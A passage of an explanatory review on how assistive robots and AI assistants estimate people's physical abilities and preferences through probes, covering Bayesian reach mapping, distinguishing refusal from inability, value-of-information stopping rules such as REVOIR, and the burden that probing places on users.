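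The robot then updates the weights with Bayes' rule. Suppose that only two simulated arms are left, with equal weights, and that one would reach the position 90% of the time and the other 20%. The first arm's weight rises to 82% if the person reaches the position and falls to 11% if they don't. The actual program changes the weights less than this, so that a few early results don't determine the estimate. For its next request, the robot searches near the estimated edge for the position where the predicted chance of success is closest to 50%, and avoids positions too similar to earlier ones.

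Liu and colleagues first tested the method on a computer, using reference ranges from an earlier study in which people wore braces that restricted their movement. They measured overlap, which is the volume of positions in both the estimate and the reference divided by the volume in at least one of them. The overlap was about 0.50 after 20 requests and 0.65 after 100, and the highest their model could reach was about 0.70. Requests spread evenly over all positions reached only about 0.10, because few of them fell near the edge of the range.

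An overlap of 0.50 can come from small errors, because they multiply across four dimensions. An estimate that was 16% too narrow in each of the four angles, and otherwise perfect, would score 0.50. A large error in one region, such as reaching overhead, could also produce that score, and would be much worse for the jars.

The person can shorten the process by describing their condition, such as a rotator cuff injury. A language model then looks up related findings in a database built from 270,000 rehabilitation articles and estimates the limits of each joint. The table compares this method with starting from no information and with starting from six evenly spaced reaches.

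| Starting point | Overlap at the start | After 10 requests | After 20 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Six evenly spaced reaches | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| The person's own description | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

A sentence of description was almost as useful as six reaches at the start, and considerably more useful later on. But a person who wrongly believes they can't raise their arm will say so, and the robot will start with too small a range. Later reaches should correct the error if the person attempts them.

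Liu and colleagues also tried the robot on ten students, who wore resistance bands and made sandwiches from bread, mustard, lettuce and cheese laid out on a table. After 20 test reaches, the robot moved an ingredient only if it predicted that the student couldn't get it, and put it down at the edge of the student's estimated reach. The students rated this as more physically engaging, at an average of 3.6 out of 5, than when the robot always brought the ingredients close or underestimated their reach. The students still got all four ingredients and took about as long to make the sandwiches as in the other conditions.

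These results are encouraging, but they come from a small group of healthy people, and the ratings don't show that everyone would want the same arrangement. Someone with a painful shoulder might be glad to have the mustard passed to them even if they could just about reach it.

### When someone doesn't try

The students had volunteered, and presumably they attempted each reach. The method relies on this because its model has no term for a person who doesn't try. It records each position as reached or not reached, and treats "not reached" as evidence that the position is out of range.

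A person who doesn't attempt the test can still greatly change the robot's estimate of their ability. Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the person's arm is healthy or stiff. A healthy arm would touch the marker at the top shelf 95% of the time, and a stiff one 5% of the time. If the person stays in their chair and the robot counts this as a failure to touch the marker, Bayes' rule raises the odds that the arm is stiff to 19 to 1.

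Suppose the robot also allows for a 30% chance that the person won't try, whether their arm is healthy or stiff. Someone with a healthy arm would then miss the marker 34% of the time, and someone with a stiff arm about 97% of the time, so a miss moves the odds to only about 3 to 1 in favour of a stiff arm. A touch still moves them to 19 to 1 in favour of a healthy arm, because a person who doesn't try never touches the marker. As with rewards, a success is safer evidence than a failure. But the 30% would be a guess, and pain makes the figure harder to choose because it can reduce both a person's ability to reach and their willingness to try.

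Repeated refusals would add to the error, because each one shrinks the estimated range and the robot would then tend to ask for something nearer. In a second task with the same students, the experimenters tightened the bands partway through to imitate fatigue. When a student failed to grasp a cube, the robot made some new test requests and then moved the cube closer. This makes sense if the student's arm is tiring, but the robot would do the same if the student just wanted to stop.

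The robot in the sandwich study already used cameras to estimate the user's joint angles, so it could have distinguished a hand that stopped just short of the target from one that never left the table. A person whose hand stops short may be unable to reach farther or may be holding back, but a robot could at least avoid recording a failure when the person didn't move. Liu and colleagues leave fatigue and the person's state of mind to future work.

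### Learning what someone can do during a task

A robot can test a person's abilities during a job by making requests and learning from what happens. In *Online Human Capability Estimation through Reinforcement Learning and Interaction*, Sun, Cohn and Leonetti (2023) simulated a robot that leads a person through a building. The robot can drive fast or slowly, and it can ask the person to open either of two doors that provide shortcuts. It loses a point for every step, gains 50 for arriving, and loses 50 whenever it leaves the person behind.

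The robot first practises on simulated people with every combination of two abilities, walking fast and opening doors, and learns the best behaviour for each combination. With a new person, it continues to learn by trial and error. After every ten actions (leaving out random experiments), it compares its own recent choices with the best behaviour for each combination. If c is a combination of abilities, its new probability is proportional to

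P(c) × π(a₁ | s₀, c) × π(a₂ | s₁, c) × … × π(a₁₀ | s₉, c)

P(c) is the previous probability of the combination. Each π is the probability that a robot trained for those abilities would have chosen action a in situation s. The robot therefore uses what it has learned to do with the person as its evidence about them.

For example, suppose the robot starts out 80% sure that the person can open doors. Suppose also that a robot trained with someone who can open doors would take the long way round a closed door 10% of the time, and one trained with someone who can't would do so 90% of the time. After the robot has taken the long way round twice, the probability that the person can open doors falls to about 5%. Once that probability is below a set threshold, the robot stops planning to ask at any door in the building, so it doesn't have to learn separately at each one that the person can't open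 it.

In Sun and colleagues' simulation, people who can open doors refuse at random 5% of the time. This does little harm, because a robot that asks twice will be refused both times only once in 400 tries. Asking remains worthwhile, so the robot keeps asking and still infers that the person can open doors.

Sun and colleagues did not simulate a person who always refuses, but the effect follows from their method. Each request would use up a step and achieve nothing, so the robot would learn to go the long way round. This is also the best behaviour with someone who can't open doors, so the estimate of this person's ability to open doors would fall towards zero. The robot would then have little opportunity to notice if the person changed their mind.

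The robot might still count someone who refuses often, but not always, as able. If a shortcut saves six steps and each request takes one, asking saves steps on average as long as the person refuses less than five times in six. The robot would probably conclude that a person who refuses four times in five can open doors and that a person who refuses every time can't, although both may be equally strong. In another simulation, where a robot and a person tidy objects on a board, a person who can't swap two objects never swaps them, and someone who disliked tidying would look the same.

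This confusion is harmless when the robot is only getting someone to a room, because the long way round is the better route whether the person can't or won't open the door. It would cause trouble if the robot used the estimate for something else, such as recommending an automatic door opener. Sun and colleagues suggest reusing estimates across tasks as future work, but a robot that did so would also carry over its mistakes about refusals.

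The estimates settled on the right answer in all reported cases, including a scavenger hunt with a physical robot, but this took hundreds of actions in the hunt and often thousands in simulation. Sun (2024), in *Robot Adaptability to People with Different Capabilities through Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the hunt took place during the COVID-19 pandemic and that the researcher was the only human participant. The hunt therefore shows that the method can run on a real robot, but it shows very little about how well the method works with people who have their own reasons for saying no. Sun also treats every ability as all or nothing, which suits an obstacle such as a door better than a partial limitation such as a stiff shoulder.

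### Free choice and instructed use

In *A Metric for Characterizing the Arm Nonuse Workspace in Post-stroke Individuals*, Dennler, Cain and colleagues (2023) measured both what 14 stroke survivors could do and what they chose to do, a comparison that neither of the previous robots makes. A robot arm held a button in 100 places in front of the patient, up to 30 cm away and 40 cm above the table. A second robot, with a face and a voice, gave the instructions. Each time the button lit up, the patient had 3.1 seconds to press it.

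In the first phase, patients could use either hand and had to be as quick and accurate as possible. In the second, they had to use the arm affected by the stroke. Each phase took about 20 minutes. Dennler and colleagues calculated nonuse by subtracting a score for spontaneous use from the patient's chance of success with the affected arm when told to use it. The spontaneous-use score depends on how often the patient chose that arm and how fast it moved, compared with ten people who had not had a stroke.

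The robot can also show where in space the nonuse occurs. One patient with an affected right arm used it for 37% of the free reaches, whereas the comparison group used the right hand in about 60% of the space. This patient avoided the right arm mainly for high targets on the right side and still used it for low ones. A test on a flat table would have missed this difference between high and low targets, which an assistive robot could use to decide whether to lower a shelf.

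In the Actual Amount of Use Test, the standard clinical measure of nonuse, the examiner has the patient do 14 everyday tasks, such as pulling out a chair and leafing through a book, while secretly recording which arm they use. The examiner then reveals the purpose and asks the patient to repeat the tasks, using the affected arm as much as possible. Nonuse is the difference between the two rounds.

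The first round works only if patients don't know about it. A patient who knows that the examiner is interested in the weak arm may deliberately use it, and the first round then measures much the same thing as the second. For the same reason, an examiner can't reliably repeat the test on a patient who knows its purpose, so it is poorly suited to tracking recovery. Filming people secretly also raises questions of consent. Some of the tasks, such as putting Polaroids into an album, are ones few people do now, and patients may choose an arm differently for an unfamiliar task.

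Dennler and colleagues use a time limit instead of secrecy. Their patients know they are being tested but have little time to plan which arm to use. Among the 13 patients who took both tests, scores on this test had a correlation of 0.693 with scores on the secret one. That is reasonable agreement, but with so few patients, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

The scores were also consistent across three sessions. Their average had a reliability of 0.908, where 1 is perfect, which implies about 0.77 for a single session. Patients' first and second scores correlated less strongly (0.66) than their second and third (0.95), so Dennler and colleagues recommend a short practice session before the test.

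If a patient has to press a button quickly and the healthy arm is faster, it makes sense to use that arm. The test doesn't distinguish this choice from habit or a dislike of using the weak arm. It measures the gap between capacity and spontaneous use well, but explaining the gap requires a further test, such as offering the extra points that persuaded Sporn and colleagues' patients to use the weaker arm.

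A household robot could copy the order of the two phases. To learn which arm someone prefers, it should watch them put the shopping away before asking them to show what the weak arm can do.

### Checking whether someone is trying

Psychologists who test memory or attention must also ask whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or effort. Some people they test are applying for disability payments, which gives them a reason to do badly. *Performance validity tests* look hard but are so easy that even people with severe brain injuries usually do well on them. The Institute of Medicine's *Psychological Testing in the Service of Disability Determination* (2015), written for the agency that decides on US disability benefits, reviews how these tests work and what their results mean.

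In one common type of validity test, the person studies a set of items, then sees pairs that each contain one studied item and one new one, and has to pick the one they saw before. Someone who remembers nothing and guesses will get about half right. On 50 pairs, a guesser would score 18 or lower about 3% of the time and 15 or lower about 0.3% of the time, so a person who scores 15 has almost certainly recognised some of the right answers and avoided them. Such a score is the strongest evidence a validity test can give. The Institute of Medicine accepts that it implies intent, but not that it proves malingering (faking for gain), because it doesn't show the person's motive.

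Few people score that low. Most who fail score above chance but below a cut-off that impaired patients usually reach. The Institute of Medicine cites a review of five such tests. On average, the tests caught 69% of the people who were not doing their best and wrongly failed 10% of those who were.

Those error rates make a single failure weak evidence that a patient is not trying. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 patients are not doing their best. Of these, 69 fail the test, but so do 90 of the 900 who are trying, so only 43% of the patients who fail are not doing their best. The overall failure rate in this example is 16%. Roor, Peters and colleagues (2023) found the same average rate in *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population*, which covered 47 studies with a total of 6,484 patients in ordinary care.

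In the four studies that left out patients who stood to gain from a poor result, 10% of patients failed. A test that wrongly fails 10% of people who are trying would produce that rate even if every patient was trying. Roor and colleagues are more optimistic. They calculate that 43% of the patients who fail in a group like this aren't trying, rising to 57% in a group where 16% fail. But they use the failure rate as the share of patients who aren't trying, which wrongly includes patients who tried and failed. The true figures are uncertain because the tests differ in accuracy.

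Roor and colleagues recommend giving several tests. In the example with 1,000 patients, failing a second test would raise the probability that someone isn't trying from 43% to 84% if the tests' errors were independent. They probably aren't fully independent, since an impairment that makes one easy memory test hard may also make another hard. According to the Institute of Medicine, 11% to 30% of people with conditions such as multiple sclerosis, schizophrenia or epilepsy score below the usual cut-offs even when they have no known reason to do badly on purpose. In one sample, everyone with an IQ below 70 failed at least one test.

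The setting may matter as much as the diagnosis. Roor and colleagues found a failure rate of 33% among clinic patients with functional seizures, which resemble epileptic seizures but have a different cause. *Cognition and metacognition in functional motor symptoms and functional seizures* reports average failure rates between 2% and 8% in all groups, including the healthy one, with no significant differences between them. The clinic patients may have had more at stake or been more unwell.

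A failed check means that a person's low scores on other tests may understate their ability. It doesn't prove that they are faking or that they have no disability, because pain, fatigue, medication and psychiatric symptoms can all keep a person from doing their best. The Institute of Medicine advises that normal scores still count, since people don't get them by failing to try.

### A check on muscles

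For strength, there is a more physical check, known as the *interpolated twitch*. The person pushes as hard as they can against a force sensor, and the examiner gives the muscle or its nerve a brief electrical pulse. If the person was already using the whole muscle, the pulse adds almost no force. If the force jumps, part of the muscle was idle. The examiner compares the jump with the twitch that the same pulse causes when the muscle is at rest:

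voluntary activation = 1 − (extra force during the push ÷ force of the twitch at rest)

If the pulse adds 2 newtons during the push and produces 10 newtons at rest, the person was activating the muscle to 80% of its capacity. Healthy people who push hard often exceed 90% but don't always reach 100%.

This method gives a percentage, and its accuracy as a test of effort depends on the examiner's cutoff, the muscle and the patients tested. A more basic limitation is that the pulse bypasses the brain. After a stroke, someone may push as hard as they can and still activate only part of the muscle, because the damaged pathways can't carry the full command. Pain can have a similar effect. A jump in force therefore shows that the muscle has unused strength, but not that the person could use it. A pulse that adds no force is easier to interpret, because it means the person is not holding back and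 the weakness is in the muscle itself.

Nobody would want a kitchen robot to give them electric shocks to test whether they can open a jar. The memory tests don't transfer directly either. A person can score below chance on a memory test, but a reaching test has no score lower than failing to reach the marker, so someone who doesn't try gets the same result as someone who can't reach it.

The idea of an easy item does transfer to the robot, which could mix its harder requests with some to touch things clearly within the person's range, such as the table in front of them. Someone who skips 30% of requests at random has an 83% chance of skipping at least one of five easy ones. Liu and colleagues' robot would not make these requests, because it chooses positions where the result is uncertain. This works well for finding the limit of someone's reach if they are trying, but it leaves out the requests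 that would best show whether they are trying.

### What a pass leaves open

Suppose the robot gives the marker test to A, B and C from the earlier model, and all of them try. A succeeds one time in ten, and B and C nine times in ten. If a person was equally likely to be any of the three, a single success cuts the probability of A to 5% and raises B and C to 47% each. The robot has nearly ruled out inability, but it can't tell whether the person dislikes pickles or finds the stretch too tiring. It would learn more about which is true by offering a jar.

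A pass also applies only to the action that the robot tested. Touching a marker at shelf height is easier than gripping a full jar there and bringing it down. Dennler and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own test, which involves pressing a button but no fine finger movements. The robot could test with a plastic jar of the same weight, but the person would lift it once, rested and with help nearby, whereas on an ordinary evening they might be tired, alone and holding a pan. Flury and colleagues' top scorers differed in everyday use, and a better clinic test would not have changed that.

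Test conditions can make people look less able as well. In Dennler and colleagues' study, patients wore a shoulder harness that kept them from leaning forward, because it was about the arm. At home, people lean, use both hands, or pull things down with tongs. Someone who can't raise their arm to the marker may have been getting jars off high shelves that way for years.

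## Which probe should come next, and when should the agent stop?

The robot that mapped people's reach asked each time for a movement it was unsure about. This works well for mapping, but a kitchen robot only needs to know enough to choose the right kind of help. After that, more requests tire the person without improving the help. To decide when to stop, the robot has to compare how much another probe would improve its decision with how much it would burden the person.

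### Reducing uncertainty or improving a decision

Many assistants choose the question that they expect to reduce their uncertainty most. They measure uncertainty as *entropy*, which is zero when the assistant is sure and highest when all the possibilities are equally likely. A question's *information gain* is the expected fall in entropy, measured in bits. Learning the result of a fair coin toss provides one bit.

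Information gain doesn't account for what the assistant will do with the answer. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant choosing between two flights by the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveller prefers would reveal something about them but wouldn't help the assistant choose a flight, whereas asking when they need to arrive would. Similarly, a robot may not know whether a person can't reach a jar on the top shelf because of a stiff shoulder or because they are short. If it would fetch the jar in both cases, it has no reason to find out.

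The *value of information* depends on what the robot would do after each possible answer:

value of information = expected payoff from choosing after the answer − expected payoff from choosing now

The value of asking can't be negative if the robot's beliefs are sound and asking changes only what the robot knows, because the robot can always ignore the answer. But the value is zero if no possible answer would change the robot's choice.

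*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a stopping rule for assistants based on language models. At each turn, the assistant estimates the value of several possible questions, subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks the question with the highest result. If no result is above zero, it stops asking and acts.

The rule makes an assistant ask more when more is at stake. Dong and colleagues gave their assistant 1 point for identifying an animal and 10 for diagnosing a disease, with the same penalty for each question. In one diagnosis, it kept asking for several rounds after an assistant that used a fixed confidence threshold had stopped.

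Across both tasks, when each question deducted 0.05 points, the assistant scored 5.01 with one language model, and the best alternative scored 3.65. When each question deducted 0.20 points, the assistant scored −0.96, while an assistant that asked nothing scored 0. An assistant that accurately estimates the value of its questions should not, on average, do worse than one that asks nothing, so this one probably overestimated that value.

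### A worked choice for A, B and C

Suppose the person in the kitchen is equally likely to be A, who cannot reach the jars, B, who does not want them, or C, who could get one but finds the stretch too tiring. The robot should fetch jars for A, leave B alone and make the shelf easier for C to reach. The right response scores 10 and a wrong one scores 0. The robot can offer to hand the person a jar, which lowers the score by 0.5, or offer a success bonus, which lowers it by 1.5 because it asks the person to stretch. The response rates are the same as in the earlier model.

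Without a probe, the robot is right a third of the time, so its expected payoff is 3.33. If it offers a jar, the person accepts with probability 0.716. If the person accepts, the best guess is A, which is right with probability 0.465. If the person refuses, the best guess is B, which is right with probability 0.859. The expected payoff with the jar offer is therefore 10 × (0.716 × 0.465 + 0.284 × 0.859), or 5.77. The table compares five plans.

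| Plan | Expected payoff | Expected cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probe | 3.33 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Bonus only | 4.97 | 1.50 | 3.47 |
| Offer only | 5.77 | 0.50 | 5.27 |
| Both, whatever the person does | 7.16 | 2.00 | 5.16 |
| Offer, then bonus only if the person accepts | 7.16 | 1.57 | 5.59 |

Always using both probes leads to better decisions than using the offer alone, but the improvement is worth less than the extra cost. The best of these plans starts with the offer and adds the bonus only after an acceptance, which saves the cost of the bonus after a refusal without making decisions worse.

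This is because a refusal almost rules out A, and B and C respond to the bonus in the same way, so whether the person makes an attempt would not change the odds between them. The robot would leave the person alone in either case, so the bonus would not be worth offering here even if it were free.

Because C accepts far more often than B, a second offer after a refusal would still provide 0.14 bits of information, not much less than the 0.17 bits the bonus would have provided at the start. But even if the person accepted, B would still be the best guess, at 65%. A robot that considered how the answer would affect its decision would therefore stop, even though holding out another jar would maximise information gain.

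After an acceptance, fetching jars straight away has an expected payoff of 4.65. Using the bonus first raises this to 6.60, a gain of 1.95, or 0.45 after subtracting 1.5 for the bonus. If the person tries for the bonus, the robot should make the shelf easier to reach. Otherwise, it should fetch the jars.

By then, another probe would add little. After an attempt, repeating the bonus would add nothing, because C would remain the best guess whatever happened. After no attempt, repeating it would add 0.72, about half its cost. A second offer would add 0.67 after an attempt and 0.57 after none, slightly more than its cost of 0.5. That would justify making the offer if the two answers were independent, as the calculation assumes. But someone who took a jar on Monday to be polite will probably do the same on Tuesday, so it would be reasonable to stop.

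The robot should probe more when the stakes are higher. If the right response were worth 2 instead of 10, the first offer would add only 0.49, so the robot should guess without probing. If the jars held medicine and the right response were worth 100, the second offer would clearly be worthwhile.

It also depends on what the robot can do. A robot that can't alter the shelf might fetch jars for C as well as A. An acceptance would then be enough to decide, and the bonus would have no value. Huang and colleagues note more generally that an answer's value depends on what the particular agent can do with it. They estimate this value by running the same agent twice from the same point, once with an extra question and once without. The agent can still ask its own questions in the second run, so the comparison doesn't credit the extra question with information the agent would have found anyway.

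### How REVOIR decides whether to ask

In the example, someone has already listed the possibilities and the response rates. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that uses a language model to supply them. Suppose a user asks for "something pickled".

REVOIR first uses the language model to list several things the user might mean, such as gherkins or onions, and to score how well each fits the conversation so far. It then turns the scores into probabilities.

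REVOIR then estimates the value of asking. The model drafts a few questions and simulates how a user would answer each one under each possibility. For each simulated answer, REVOIR updates its probabilities and estimates how well its best action would then turn out. It averages these estimates and subtracts the burden on the user of reading the question and writing the answer.

The value of acting is the expected result of going ahead now. If the user can correct a mistake, REVOIR adds the expected result of a second attempt, weighted by the chance that the user will need to correct the first, and subtracts a penalty for the correction. It asks only if asking has the higher value, then updates its beliefs with the real answer and starts again.

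Suppose the right jar is worth 1, the wrong jar is worth 0, and REVOIR estimates a 60% chance that the user wants gherkins. If asking reveals which jar the user wants but carries a penalty of 0.1, it is worth 0.9. Bringing the gherkins without asking is worth 0.6, so REVOIR should ask. Now suppose the user can exchange the wrong jar for the right one, with a penalty of 0.2. Bringing the gherkins is then worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.92, so REVOIR should bring them. This action serves as a probe, and in most cases the user doesn't have to answer anything.

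Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this with ambiguous general-knowledge questions, such as who played Santa in a film with several versions. In one set of tests, REVOIR asked an average of 5.2 clarifying questions when its first answer was final. When the simulated user could correct that answer, REVOIR asked an average of 2.4 questions and received 1.2 corrections, and its answers were about as good. A version that chose questions for their information gain asked about eight in both cases, and its answers were slightly worse.

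Acting first works only if people correct the agent's mistakes. Nine people read some of the conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, and more than half of those 10 conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users may therefore let more mistakes stand than REVOIR assumes. Someone who takes an unwanted jar and says thank you also leaves the agent's mistake uncorrected.

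The household tests used the *ADAPT* benchmark (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025). An agent in a text-based kitchen has to make breakfast for one of 16 simulated people, each with about 14 preferences that the agent can't see, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served before food. The agent can ask about these preferences, and a program then checks how many of the relevant ones the agent satisfied. The table shows results for people whose preferences the agents had not encountered before.

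| Agent | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Trained to ask useful questions | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, given examples of other people's preferences | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Told every preference in advance | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR did about as well with two questions as the agent that always asked did with 22, and it did better once it had examples, although it had to ask all its questions before starting to cook and the other agents could ask at any point. Even an agent that knew every preference satisfied only about two thirds of them, so part of the difficulty was carrying out the plan, which more questions would not have fixed.

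All the hidden facts in ADAPT are preferences. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also assume that the user leaves every physical action to the agent, so it never matters whether the user could have made the omelette. To handle the jars, REVOIR would need added possibilities about ability and effort, such as "wants the jars but can't reach them". Its model of the user would have to predict attempts and refusals as well as spoken answers. Its options would have to include lowering the shelf and offering a bonus, each with its own penalty. It would also need to give less weight to answers about ability than to answers about preference, because people are usually right about which milk they like but can be wrong about how far they can reach.

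Without examples, REVOIR did much better when it kept a separate probability for each preference than when it compared complete lists of preferences (49.5–51% against 33–36%). That method would not carry over directly to wanting and ability, because a month of untouched jars links the two. The robot that only watched the shelf was left with three equally likely possibilities: the person wants the jars but can't reach them, can reach them but doesn't want them, or neither wants them nor can reach them. The chance that the person wants the jars is therefore one in three, and so is the chance that they can reach them. A robot that stored only those two numbers and treated them as independent would multiply them and get a one-in-nine chance that the person both wants the jars and can easily get them, which the month of watching had already all but ruled out.

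### Setting up a revealing choice

A robot can also act so that the person's next ordinary action reveals what it needs to know. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) developed an early version for self-driving cars in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*. To find out whether a nearby driver is paying attention, the car edges into the driver's lane. An attentive driver reacts, but a distracted one may not. The car chooses its movements by weighing expected information gain against its other goals, such as avoiding a crash.

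Sadigh and colleagues tested the method on eight people in a driving simulator, who either watched the road or played a game on a phone. The car judged their attention more accurately when it probed than when it only observed them. It also backed off when the driver seemed distracted.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, apply the idea to shared tasks. They look for *critical decision points*, situations where people with different goals would act differently next. For each possible goal, the robot has a collection of ways a person might pursue it. It uses these to work out how likely each next action would be under each goal, then adds up the differences in likelihood between every pair of goals. A high total marks a critical decision point.

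For example, a person and a robot might be making either a salad or a stew, which share many ingredients. If the robot starts putting vegetables in a pan, it may spoil a salad. It would do better to finish gathering the ingredients both dishes need. The person then has to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan, which reveals the dish.

The robot finds such moves by looking four actions ahead, considering only the most likely actions at each step. It gives priority to actions that suit many of the possible recipes and that lead to a revealing choice by the person. The robot did worse in tests that used only one of these criteria.

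Ghose and colleagues simulated a person and a robot taking turns to make 30 recipes, which needed 18.7 steps on average. The pair took 0.70 extra steps with their method, compared with 7.02 with a method based on Sadigh and colleagues' information gain, and 11.0 with one that kept updating its estimate of the recipe and helped with the most likely one. The information-gain robot tended to commit to specific ingredients too early, for example by fetching an onion for a smoothie. A version of the new method that ignored earlier actions took 9.46 extra steps, because the same action can mean different things at different stages of a recipe.

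A physical robot then made two of the recipes with one of the researchers. It took one extra step on one recipe and three on the other, compared with between seven and ten for the other methods. In a game of hide-and-seek, a robot steered a hider towards places where their route would reveal their destination. It caught a hider controlled by a researcher in 27 time steps on average. A robot that just tried to get close took 24 steps longer, and one that searched at random took 39 longer. These demonstrations are encouraging, but the people in them were either simulated or members of the team.

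The cooking task also leaves out inaction, which is what makes the jars difficult. Ghose and colleagues assume that people act rationally, make no mistakes and keep the same goal. Their simulated people cannot wait or pass, and can always do what their recipe requires. The person in the kitchen does nothing, so the robot has to find a situation in which people with different reasons for doing nothing would behave differently. It could leave a jar on the counter while putting away the shopping. A and C would probably take some pickles at lunch, but B probably wouldn't. This gives the robot much the same information as holding out a jar, without asking the person to respond to an offer.

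### What breaks the calculation

All of these methods rely on a model of how people respond. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR with simulated users who brushed off a fifth of its questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR had no model of such users, but its answers were still the best or nearly the best among the methods compared. A misleading refusal is more dangerous than these replies, which obviously contain no information, because it looks like a real answer.

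Suppose a fourth kind of person, D, is as common as each of the other three. D is like C but dislikes being served by a robot, and so accepts a jar as rarely as B does. The right response for D is to make the shelf easier to reach. A robot whose model includes only A, B and C stops probing after a refusal and leaves the person alone, which it calculates is right 86% of the time. Leaving the person alone would in fact be right 46% of the time, and making the shelf easier to reach would be right 54% of the time. The robot wouldn't investigate further, because its calculation leaves out D and so gives no value to a probe that separates B from D. It could reduce this risk somewhat by reserving some probability for reasons outside its model, and by occasionally leaving a jar on the counter even when its confidence is high.

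Looking only one probe ahead can also end the probing too early. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that REVOIR does this. Suppose again that the right response is worth 100 and the person has just refused a jar. One more offer has no value by itself, because B remains the best guess even if the person accepts. But two acceptances in a row would make C the best guess. Offering again, and then once more if the person accepts, would add about 4.7 to the expected payoff at an expected cost of about 0.7, but a robot that looked only one probe ahead would never make the first of these offers. With a payoff of 10, the same plan would add less than it cost, so stopping was the right choice in the original example.

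Another weak point is that the robot cannot observe how much each probe burdens the person. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, which they describe as a simplification. In its question-answering tests, REVOIR applies no penalty to a message until it passes a word limit. Neither measures how much more tiresome questions become as they accumulate. In the example with A, B and C, the first offer is a fairly safe choice, since it would still be worthwhile at five times its assumed burden. The bonus is much less safe. It adds 1.95 after an acceptance, so if the burden of stretching for the jar is 2 instead of 1.5, the robot should not ask for it.

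Finally, the answer may go out of date. Sadigh and colleagues assume that a driver's state stays the same throughout an encounter, which is reasonable for a few seconds on a road. But a kitchen robot may help someone for months, during which a shoulder can heal or get worse. Suppose the robot assigns a 95% probability that a person can reach the shelf, and each week there is a 5% chance that this ability changes, in either direction. After ten weeks without new evidence, the probability should be only 66%, and a probe that was not worthwhile at the start may be worthwhile by then.

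Fatigue can change whether a person is able to do a task within a single day. Someone who reaches the shelf easily at breakfast may be unable to by supper, and a robot that averaged the two would have the wrong estimate at both times. Separate estimates for morning and evening would be better, although the robot would need more probes to learn them.

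## What does probing cost the person, and who decides?

In the example with A, B and C, the burden of each probe was an arbitrary number that combined several different effects on the person. An offer interrupts them. A stretch can tire or hurt them, and failing at it may be embarrassing. Afterwards the robot has a record of what they cannot do. The person in the kitchen is better placed than the robot's manufacturer to decide how much each of these counts.

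### Interruption, fatigue and failure

People mind interruptions even when the help is useful. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, gave 30 people scenarios in which an assistant did work nobody had requested. Participants often rejected help that competed with what they were doing. They accepted help prepared while they were inactive, such as overnight, even if they would have to correct the result. They also preferred the assistant to wait even when helping at once would have caused no conflict over deadlines or computing power, so they seem to have valued being left to concentrate.

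A robot could avoid interrupting anyone by lowering the shelf overnight, but the person might like this less than an offer to lower it. Oh and colleagues distinguish between preparing an action, suggesting it and carrying it out. In their study, participants' trust fell sharply after a single case in which the assistant took more or less initiative than they wanted, even though its work was correct. Their trust did not necessarily recover when the assistant returned to the level they preferred. The participants were reacting to scenarios, and people who live with a robot may react differently. Language models that judged the assistants' trustworthiness mostly rewarded correct work and largely missed the effect of misjudged initiative, so a developer who tests a probing robot only on simulated people could miss it too.

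The time a test takes is easier to measure than the physical burden it puts on the person. Dennler and colleagues' button test and Hafen's sessions with toddlers both took a long time, but their length doesn't show how tired anyone was.

Rare injuries can matter more than tiredness. After the person accepted a jar, offering the success bonus was worth 0.45 more than its assumed burden. If a bad fall counts as a loss of 1,000 on the same scale, or 100 times the value of choosing the right help, a one-in-2,000 chance of a fall would subtract 0.5 and cancel the gain. A robot can't estimate a chance that small from one person's behaviour, so it would be safer to rule out risky stretches than to weigh their risk against the bonus's benefit.

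The most efficient tests make people fail often in front of a machine. The robot that maps people's reach tends to choose requests with a predicted 50% chance of success, so someone who attempts 20 of them can expect to fail about ten. It could instead choose requests that the person would manage 80% of the time. Each of those provides at most 0.72 bits of information instead of 1, so the robot would need about 28 requests instead of 20 to learn as much, and the person would fail five or six. Some people would gladly make eight more reaches to avoid four or five failures. Others would rather finish sooner, and the robot could ask which they prefer.

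Repeated offers of help also intrude on a person, and this harm is hard to measure because each offer adds only a little. In *(Computer) Vision in Action*, Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues (2026) filmed a blind woman looking for a stain on a blanket, first with an AI voice agent and then with an experienced human helper on the phone. The agent was less useful because, unlike the human, it did not take the initiative in response to what the camera showed. However, Rudaz and colleagues question whether agents should copy everything human helpers do, because starting a new action imposes a view of what deserves attention. For example, a robot that keeps mentioning the top shelf treats it as a problem, when the person may have arranged the kitchen years ago so that they never need it.

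### Who gets probed most

A test is most useful when the robot is unsure, so people whose abilities are uncertain or changeable get the most tests. Suppose the right help scores 10, the wrong help scores 0, and a perfectly accurate reach test lowers the score by 1. Testing is then worthwhile once the robot is less than 90% sure. If a healthy person's ability to reach the shelf has a 0.5% chance of changing each week, the robot's confidence takes 23 weeks to fall that far after a test. For someone with a fluctuating illness and a 5% chance, it takes three weeks. The healthy person gets about two tests a year and the ill person about 17.

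The ill person probably also finds each test more tiring. If the robot assumes the same burden for everyone, it will most often test the people who suffer most from testing. One remedy is to let each person set a limit, such as one test a month, and let the robot decide how best to use the tests allowed.

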